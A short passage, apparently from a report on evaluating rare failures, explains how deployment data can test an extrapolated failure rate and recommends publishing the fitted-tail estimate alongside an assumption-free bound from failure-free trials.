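Deployment eventually provides the missing data, if someone detects and counts the failures. A forecast of one failure in a million uses implies about ten failures in ten million, and observing 25 would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. Until then, an evaluator can publish the extrapolated rate alongside the bound that needs no assumption about the tail, for example "one in a million if the fitted tail continues, and at most 0.3% based on 1,000 trials without a failure".
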